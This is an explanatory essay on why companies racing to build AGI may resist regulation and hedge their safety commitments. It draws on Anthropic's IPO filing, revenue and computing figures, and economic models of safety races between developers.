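# Why companies racing to build artificial general intelligence may resist regulation, and what that does to their safety commitments

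## The companies, the rules in dispute and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and answer its customers without retraining. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the companies that want to build it define it differently. Several have made it their stated goal, and they compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable models, and the companies lobby over the content of those rules.

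Some critics argue that competition pushes these companies to resist regulation, whatever their leaders believe about the dangers, and that it also explains why their public safety commitments tend to include escape clauses. The argument draws on the economics of pollution and of races for a single prize. Critics who make it also have to explain why some of these companies have asked for binding rules and why, since September 2026, leading AI executives have publicly supported a slower pace.

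### Who is competing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Three American companies clearly qualify as of December 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models.

Commentators disagree about which companies lead. The finance writer Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, says the leaders are Anthropic and Google. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, and Google has its own chips, cloud service and channels to consumers. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also called the frontier a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie at about 174 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. It is safer to count Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all as leaders,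 because Pejic mostly ranks access to money and Parekh set out to compare only two companies.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, by the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, and Pejic puts both companies' growth at roughly 50% a quarter, though OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. To meet these commitments, the companies need revenue to keep rising, which makes it expensive to release a model late.

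Meta and xAI are further behind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* reports that xAI reached the stock market by merging with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Pejic judges that Llama and Grok both lack weight in the market. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Musk conceded in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. But SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, so the leaders can't assume that a rival who is behind today will stay behind.

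The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai is a much smaller business than the American leaders. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic now takes in more than that on an average day. The technical gap is far narrower. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

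The gap between American and Chinese models looks narrower on some measures than on others. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Caixin Global (2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that puts the performance gap at 2.7%, which sounds much smaller. These figures are compatible, since the best model from six months ago may score only a few per cent below today's best.

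Forecasts have varied more than the measurements. In July, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap within weeks. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes. Either way, a lead in this industry lasts months, so a developer that holds a model back for three months gives up a good part of its lead.

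### Four more terms

A race here means a contest in which a developer's reward depends on being ahead of rivals as well as on what it builds. Two drug firms seeking the same patent are in a race, because the firm that files second may have an equally good molecule but no right to sell it. The AI race is less severe because the runner-up still has customers. AI companies tend to avoid the word "race" in public. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, dismisses this reluctance and describes a race to AGI, for talent and for the best models.

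Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk its models pose. For example, a carmaker that delays a new car by three months to repeat its crash tests has made a safety investment, even if the tests were cheap.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who chose the action. The standard example is a paper mill that pollutes the river for a town downstream. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the damage, even if they never bought anything from the developer.

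A safety commitment is a developer's voluntary public promise about how it will test, secure, delay or withhold its models. In July 2023, for example, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration, although no law required them to, that they would put their products through internal and external security testing before release.

### What regulation asks of a developer

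Proposals to regulate AI would require very different things, so a company can easily favour one and oppose another.

The lightest rules require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish the results of their safety tests. Under a disclosure rule, the company still decides whether to release a model, although publication may make a bad decision embarrassing.

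Other rules would require testing before release. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier California bill that would have mandated safety tests for the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The burden of such a rule depends heavily on what happens after a failed test. A rule that only requires the developer to record the failure is close to a disclosure rule, while one that requires it to hold the model back can delay release by months.

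Legal liability holds a company responsible after it has caused harm or broken a duty. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 is a small-scale example. It makes companies liable if they fail to tell consumers that they are using generative AI when state consumer law requires it. Liability for a catastrophe would be different because the possible damages have no obvious limit.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce began to require export licences for certain frontier models from Anthropic, while allowing their release to specified trusted partners. Export licences cover where a model may go, but a broader licensing scheme could cover whether a company may train or sell one.

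Finally, some proposals would limit speed or scale directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit creating systems that exceed human abilities on most tasks. A less drastic limit might cap the computing power that goes into a model, or how fast capability may grow.

Some government schemes look like rules but are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026, for example, lets developers give the federal government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before wider release. A company's agreement to take part is therefore closer to a safety commitment than to compliance with a rule.

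### The argument

The case for expecting trouble rests on four premises.

1. Being ahead pays very well. Frontier models already bring in billions of dollars a quarter, and a system that could replace much of human labour would be worth far more.
2. Safety work and legal duties cost money or time.
3. Much of the possible harm falls on people outside the company.
4. One company's restraint does not bind its rivals.

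All of these can be disputed. The second is probably the weakest as a general claim, because some safety work brings in revenue. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. The third is a matter of degree, because a developer whose model caused a disaster would face lawsuits and lose customers. The fourth holds only as long as no law or agreement changes it. Siegler, writing in August 2026, compared the mood at the time to the yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake, but pointed out that AI had no formal agreement of that kind. Without one, a developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, as a driver would.

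Three conclusions follow, and a reader can accept one of them and reject the others.

One prediction is that developers will invest too little in safety, meaning less than the public would choose if it bore the costs and made the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could delay a model by three months for further testing. The delay would cost it $3 billion: $2.5 billion in business lost to rivals and $0.5 billion because the remaining sales come late. The testing would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, including $1 billion that the developer itself would have borne. The delay is worth it for society as a whole, but the developer would be paying $3 billion to save $1 billion, so it releases the model on time.

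In this example, the race leads the developer to release without waiting. With no rivals, waiting would cost the developer only $0.5 billion and save it $1 billion, so it would wait. But if its own share of the harm were $0.2 billion, it would release on time even as a monopolist, because nearly all the harm would fall on others. Competition and externality are separate causes of the same failure, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. Formal models do not all agree on how much competition lowers safety investment.

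It also follows that developers will resist some rules but not others. With the same numbers, suppose a law made every developer wait three months. No business would move to rivals, the cost to each developer would fall to $0.5 billion, and a company with $1 billion of harm at stake should welcome the law. The company with only $0.2 billion at stake should still oppose it, as should one that expects to lose a lot of business to rivals the law can't reach, for instance in another country. A common rule addresses the fourth premise but not the third. Resistance therefore depends largely on whom the rule binds and how much of the harm would come back to the company, so it is too crude to say that "companies in a race will fight regulation".

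The last conclusion is that companies will make safety commitments they can get out of. A company has good reasons to promise something, because customers and employees want reassurance and a credible promise may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. But an unconditional promise is dangerous for the company if a rival can ignore the same risk and take the market. The obvious compromise is a promise that the company may relax if its competitors do not match it, or one vague enough to leave the decision to the company. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, so promises should get firmer wherever a law binds everyone to the same standard.

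The argument is about incentives and does not depend on anyone lying. A chief executive who is frightened of AI and one who thinks the fear is silly have the same rivals and answer to similar investors. The frightened one may have an extra reason to keep going, because they believe a less careful company would otherwise build AGI first. That belief can be sincere and still lead to the same release date. A developer that slows down on its own is also likely to lose revenue, and with it the computing power for its next model, so over time the companies left at the frontier will tend to be those that did not slow down.

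However, a company's founders, staff or concern for its reputation may outweigh these incentives in a particular case. Motives are also hard to infer from positions on single bills. A company may oppose a bill because it is badly written, or support one because the compliance costs would put a smaller competitor out of business. If both opposition and support count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could show the argument to be wrong. Evidence against it should include a developer backing a rule that cost it more than its rivals, or keeping an expensive promise after a competitor had gained by dropping the same one.

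## What replacing human labour is worth to an AI developer

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is commercial, so a system could meet it without being conscious or able to pass for a person in conversation, if it did well enough at the work employers pay people to do. Employers could pay for such a system with the money they now spend on wages.

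### Why wages set the price

Companies usually buy software by the seat, paying a yearly fee for each employee who uses it. The software helps the employee, so a buyer will pay at most what the saved time is worth. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. The buyer's alternative to an agent is to hire somebody, so the buyer will pay up to roughly what the hire would cost. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, said in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

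Code was the first large market of this kind. *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes this to the fact that a machine can check the result. If a six-hour programming task takes one hour and the program passes its tests, the finance department can calculate the tool's value the same day. No one can make the same calculation for a marketing campaign that feels more creative. One entrepreneur, who had run a team of 20 two years earlier, told 陆 that a core team of two now gets more done, but gave agents only part of the credit.

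Developers mostly charge business customers by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes, rather than billing for a share of a salary. But Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the number of tokens a piece of work uses rises with its estimated value, so the bill tends to follow the value of the work even though nobody negotiates it that way.

### Anthropic's prospectus

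Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the best public evidence of how a developer sees this market. An American company files this form before it sells shares to the public. Securities law makes the company liable for false statements in it, so it is stronger evidence than a speech or a blog post.

In August 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic would put its potential market at $30 trillion, nearly 40% of the value of the US stock market. Anthropic had not explained the number. Its IPO filing in October gave a larger one and a method. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes the filing as saying Anthropic believes that the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". A note in the filing defines this value as those workers' wages. The total is about 27 times what businesses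 outside China spend on enterprise software, which is almost $1.5 trillion a year according to an analyst cited by Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

The figure for knowledge workers' pay also looks very high. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, and the International Labour Organization puts labour income at a little over half of output. If the pay figure is right, knowledge workers earn about two-thirds of the world's labour income, which suggests that Anthropic defines knowledge work broadly.

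A prospectus normally narrows its total market to the part the company can serve, and then to the part it can expect to win. Anthropic's gives only the total, as Cape Fear Advisors point out. The filing also describes making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", but wages that employers continue to pay those workers do not become revenue for an AI company. Other companies have given investors similar figures. Parekh compares Anthropic's with the $28.5 trillion that SpaceX claimed in June, and Fortune notes that Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019. Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the total it had claimed.

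Anthropic's sales are small next to the $40 trillion wage bill but have grown very fast. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, by Parekh's reading of the filing. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of about $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of the wage bill. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. But the customers of a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then, based on the "net revenue retention" of about 900% reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

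For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $60 on research and development and under $15 on serving paying customers, according to Parekh. AI is doing a growing share of the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this process as the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. In the amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic also treats this development as a risk factor. It warns, Rijo reports, that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that brings in extra safety rules.

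### One job, and who keeps the saving

The numbers in this example are invented. An employer pays $100,000 a year for an analyst, including taxes and benefits. An AI system can do the same work with $10,000 of computing, but paying someone to check the output costs the employer another $10,000. Replacing the analyst therefore saves a total of $80,000 a year. The price of the AI system determines how the developer and the employer divide that saving.

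| Per year, illustrative | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price the employer pays the developer | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer's computing cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Employer's cost of checking | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer keeps | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Employer keeps | $40,000 | $75,000 |

With no rival, the developer could charge up to $90,000 before the employer would rather keep the analyst. If a rival sells something nearly as good for $15,000, the developer has to match that price. The technology is equally useful in both columns, but the developer earns eight times as much in the first. How much a developer earns therefore depends on its lead over rivals, which gives it a strong reason to stay ahead even if being second would still be profitable.

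Other companies will want a share too. In 陆's own example, AI cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $60. Of the $40 saved, the business that needed the task done might keep $20, a cloud company $5 and the firm that built the agent $5. That leaves $10 for the model developer, and competition will pass some of it on to customers.

The table doesn't include the analyst's loss. Suppose the analyst finds another job that pays $30,000 a year less. The $80,000 gain is larger than this loss, so the winners could compensate the analyst in full and still be well ahead, but the transaction doesn't require them to. Economists treat this kind of loss differently from river pollution because the analyst's lost income is somebody else's saving, whereas poisoned fish are a loss to everyone. Even so, the developer doesn't bear the analyst's loss, and the analyst can vote.

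Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the prospectus for treating job displacement and catastrophic risk only as things that might cost Anthropic money. This is partly because the law requires a prospectus to disclose risks to investors. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the risks to everyone else.

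### What a three-month delay costs

Delay is expensive for a developer because of growth as well as the wage bill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer earns $20 billion a quarter and that its revenue grows by 40% a quarter as long as it keeps releasing new models. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a slowdown reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the developer holds back its next model for three months to test it, its revenue stays flat for a quarter and then grows as before. In the worse case, a tenth of its customers also leave for a rival during the delay.

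| Revenue, $ billion, illustrative | On time | Three months late | Late, and a tenth of customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 28.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Second quarter | 39.2 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Third quarter | 54.9 | 39.2 | 35.3 |
| Fourth quarter | 76.8 | 54.9 | 49.4 |
| Year | 198.9 | 142.1 | 127.9 |

The wait costs $57 billion in the first year, nearly three times what the developer was earning per quarter when it decided to wait. If customers also leave, it costs $71 billion. Nearly all of the cost comes from the growth rate. At 10% growth per quarter, the same wait with no lost customers would cost about $9 billion.

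Assuming that growth stops completely overstates the loss. New models do drive sales, and those that Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But many of the customers paying for them had switched from an older Claude and would have kept paying for it. If Anthropic still grew 20% on its old models during the quarter of waiting, the loss would fall from $57 billion to $28 billion. Both figures are lost revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller.

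In this example, only $14 billion of the $71 billion cost comes from customers who leave, so most of the cost remains even if every rival has to wait as well. In the earlier example of a $3 billion delay, most of the loss was business that went to rivals, so a common rule removed most of the developer's reason to object. A developer whose market is growing at 40% a quarter has reason to dislike even a delay that applies to everyone.

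A delay that applies to all developers is expensive for a company this valuable, even though it only postpones sales. An investor who expects 10% a year from a company worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value after its first day of trading, should mark it down by about $41 billion if all of its future profits arrive three months late.

Recursive self-improvement gives a developer even more to gain, because a model that speeds up research brings forward every model after it. However, a developer can keep using a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, so a rule that delays only release would cost it three months of sales without interrupting that research. A rule against training the model, or against using it internally, would stop both the sales and the model's use in research.

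### Computing bills that do not shrink

A developer also has to pay for its computers whether or not it has a new model to sell. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the contracts run for as long as two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments beyond that total. Many of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments even if it leaves the machines idle. Fried notes that many of its customers, however, pay by use and have not committed to stay for years.

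A developer also has to guess its computing bills in advance. Anthropic contracts for most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Parekh. If it orders too little, it has to rent the rest at short notice for a much higher price. That happened in the third quarter, when $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. If it orders too much, it needs revenue to pay for the surplus, and a delayed model makes the surplus larger.

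This pressure is real but easy to exaggerate. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale, so it could get through one flat quarter, or several. It may also not owe the full value of some contracts. The arrangement with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can't easily survive a permanent end to growth, because it signed the contracts expecting to grow. So the bills probably make a single delayed release less of a threat than a rule that would slow the whole industry for years.

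### Customers and investors as allies

In the analyst example, the employer keeps at least half of the saving. Employers who expect savings on that scale have their own reasons to oppose a law that would delay the next model. More than 11,900 customers now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, including banks, manufacturers and law firms that have lobbyists. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have even more at stake. They sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it.

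Ordinary savers have invested too. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for members of the public. Early trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Cape Fear Advisors had calculated that at $2 trillion, about three-quarters of the price would be payment for future growth. A law that lowered expected growth by a few percentage points would therefore reduce the value of many people's savings.

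Shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic, however. A company that the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. In principle, then, the founders could accept a costly delay and investors could not vote them out. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay employees in stock. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic will need more computing power than it has contracted for, which would require financing.

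The alliance between developers and their customers is also weakened by their differing interests. A bank that relies on Claude wants better models, but it may also want a regulator to have inspected them, so that it isn't to blame if something goes wrong. Customers gain most when several developers compete on price, while a developer would prefer to have no close rival.

### How much of the prize a developer can keep

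If prices fall far enough, nearly all the value of automated labour will go to its buyers, and the $40 trillion will be a poor guide to what a developer stands to earn. There are signs of this. Brunicki told Fortune that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt specialised models built on cheap open systems. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were cutting back on AI, and cast doubt on the idea that the market would be winner-take-all. In September, Nolan's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that business spending on AI was falling.

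Anthropic's accounts don't yet show competition reducing its margins. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, so it has been keeping more of each dollar as competition has grown. By the standard accounting measure, its gross margin (what is left after the direct cost of serving customers) was about 85%. Parekh thinks this figure is too high because it leaves out computing for free users and fees to cloud partners, and cites analysts who put the margin in the low 60s. Both figures are far above the third of the price that the developer keeps in the second column of the table. But these are the margins of a company at or near the front, so they don't show that a developer could fall behind and still keep as much.

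Slow adoption would also reduce what a developer could earn from replacing labour. A model that can do a job still has to be connected to a company's records, and someone has to answer for its mistakes. Anthropic has gone further in adopting AI than almost any other employer, and by August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that output per employee rose, but that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In the analyst example, that would raise the cost of checking from $10,000 to about $50,000 and reduce the total saving from $80,000 to $40,000.

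If replacing human labour turns out to be worth less than expected, the incentive to resist regulation is weaker but doesn't go away. A developer decides whether to fight a bill based on what it expects to earn, and investors have already put in money on the assumption that those earnings will be large.

### Jobs and wages so far

Job losses could make regulation more likely, because people who lose work to AI, or fear that they will, may demand the rules that developers would rather avoid. The prospectus warns investors of a political backlash. How soon this happens depends partly on whether AI is already taking jobs, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best.

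National counts of white-collar jobs alone aren't enough to tell whether AI is reducing office hiring. In the United States, interest rates rose sharply from 2022 and technology companies reversed a pandemic hiring spree, just as offices were starting to use chatbots. Any of these could explain a fall in office hiring since then. Separating their effects would require comparing similar firms, or similar occupations, that differ in how much they use AI.

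Labour's share of income is just as hard to interpret. In the United States it has drifted down since the 1970s, so the decline began long before chatbots could have caused it. A further fall would be expected if machines were replacing workers, but it would also occur if chipmakers and cloud companies were making enormous profits from an investment boom while everyone else's job stayed the same.

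Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring as agents spread, as one would expect if agents were taking over beginners' work. But the company's total headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the filing. A company whose sales are growing rapidly can automate heavily and still need more people, while an insurer in a flat market might use the same tools to employ fewer.

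In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's economists also model the US economy of 2030. In their projections, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than anything on record. These projections come from an interested party and can't settle the matter. They do suggest that the futures in which a developer could earn a sizeable part of $40 trillion are also the ones that hurt knowledge workers, since earnings on that scale presumably require such growth.

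### Taxing or cushioning automation

One response is to allow automation and share the proceeds. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. Some AI developers' leaders have also suggested taxes on their own industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, for an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, with the proceeds going to every adult. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models, for redistribution. Amodei conceded that this was not in Anthropic's economic interest.

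At Anthropic's current rate of sales, a 3% levy would raise about $2 billion a year, while Altman's tax on a company worth $1.75 trillion would take shares worth about $44 billion. For the analyst who lost $30,000 a year, the 3% levy would raise $1,500 if the developer had no close rival, and $450 if competition had pushed the price down to $15,000. In that second case, most of the gain would go to the employer, so a tax on developers alone would miss it.

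Support for such taxes is some evidence that a developer's leaders take the losses seriously, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a limit on speed. In the delay example, a 3% levy would take about $6 billion of the on-time developer's revenue in the first year, roughly a tenth of what the three-month wait would cost. A tax on every developer's revenue also wouldn't change which of them is ahead, so a chief executive could sincerely ask for the tax and still lobby against the delay.

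## How competition can lower safety investment

Several economists and AI researchers have modelled how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead of its rivals. They mostly look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than if they had all chosen differently. For example, when everyone at a concert stands up to see better, nobody gets a better view than when all were seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

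### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of this competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

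A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

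Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their hostility rises. It increases with μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, for example, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The paper's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
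|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team's safety depends on its lead over the second. It can be careful if the lead is large, but it takes no precautions if the two are level. Anthropic and OpenAI would be close to this worst case, since their best public models tie on Epoch AI's capability index.

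Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to beat all the others. With μ = 5 and hostility of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both hostility and μ are low.

Competition is the only thing that lowers safety in this model. Each team counts a disaster as a total loss to itself, and it takes full precautions if there is no hostility between teams. The model exaggerates the pressure on today's developers in one respect, because a company that comes second in AI can still profit, which has the same effect as lower hostility.

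### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

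They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explained that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well race and hope to win.

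In an example with invented numbers, a firm values winning the race safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −30, whoever causes it. Any firm's AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and a rival's win is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9. If three rivals will race regardless, the firm can expect −9 if it stays out and −7.25 if it joins with an equal chance of winning. It joins, although all four firms would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would be worth 0.

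Doubling the loss from a catastrophe wouldn't change the firm's decision. Staying out would then be worth −18 and joining −16.25, so joining would still be better by 1.75. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when firms invest. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the shared catastrophe gets worse.

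However, the example assumes that the fourth firm adds no risk by joining. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 40%, joining would be worth −10.5 and the firm would stay out. It would break even if its entry raised the chance to about 35%. A chief executive who says "they will build it anyway" is therefore claiming both that rivals won't stop and that one more company in the race adds little danger. The second claim is harder to believe of a leading company, whose releases set the pace for everyone else.

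The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are many firms, it also raises the risk of catastrophe, but when there are few, it can lower that risk because the firms can do more safety work alongside their research. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe when there are only a few developers.

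Not every model predicts that adding rivals makes AI development less safe. Polborn (2025) studied a similar contest and found that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more reduces recklessness. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to deploy too early or too late. A firm rushes when being first pays well, but it may hold back if it can learn from its rivals' experiments. Waiting makes more sense for a company that is behind than for one whose lead is worth billions of dollars a quarter.

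The models' results are thus much more consistent for the step from one developer to two than for that from three to five. Mergers that left two developers wouldn't necessarily end the problem, because two developers can still race.

### How much faster three developers go

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up the research. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

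In Gan's model, the danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. Developers who go slower know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer at that level with a dangerous system. In most of the cases Gan considers, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the total risk.

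Gan measures the risk of catastrophe as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 12% means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. Suppose all three developers could cut cumulative hazard by 3% by waiting one more month. Waiting would cost them 0.25% of their final payoff, because money that arrives later is worth less. As a group, they should take the extra month.

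A developer deciding alone gains only 1% from delaying, because its delay removes only its own third of the hazard. It loses the same 0.25% by waiting, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize, which is commercial leadership of the industry. In Gan's calibration, a developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. At the margin, a month's delay reduces a developer's payoff by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win. The developer would lose 2.75% to gain 1%, so it does not wait.

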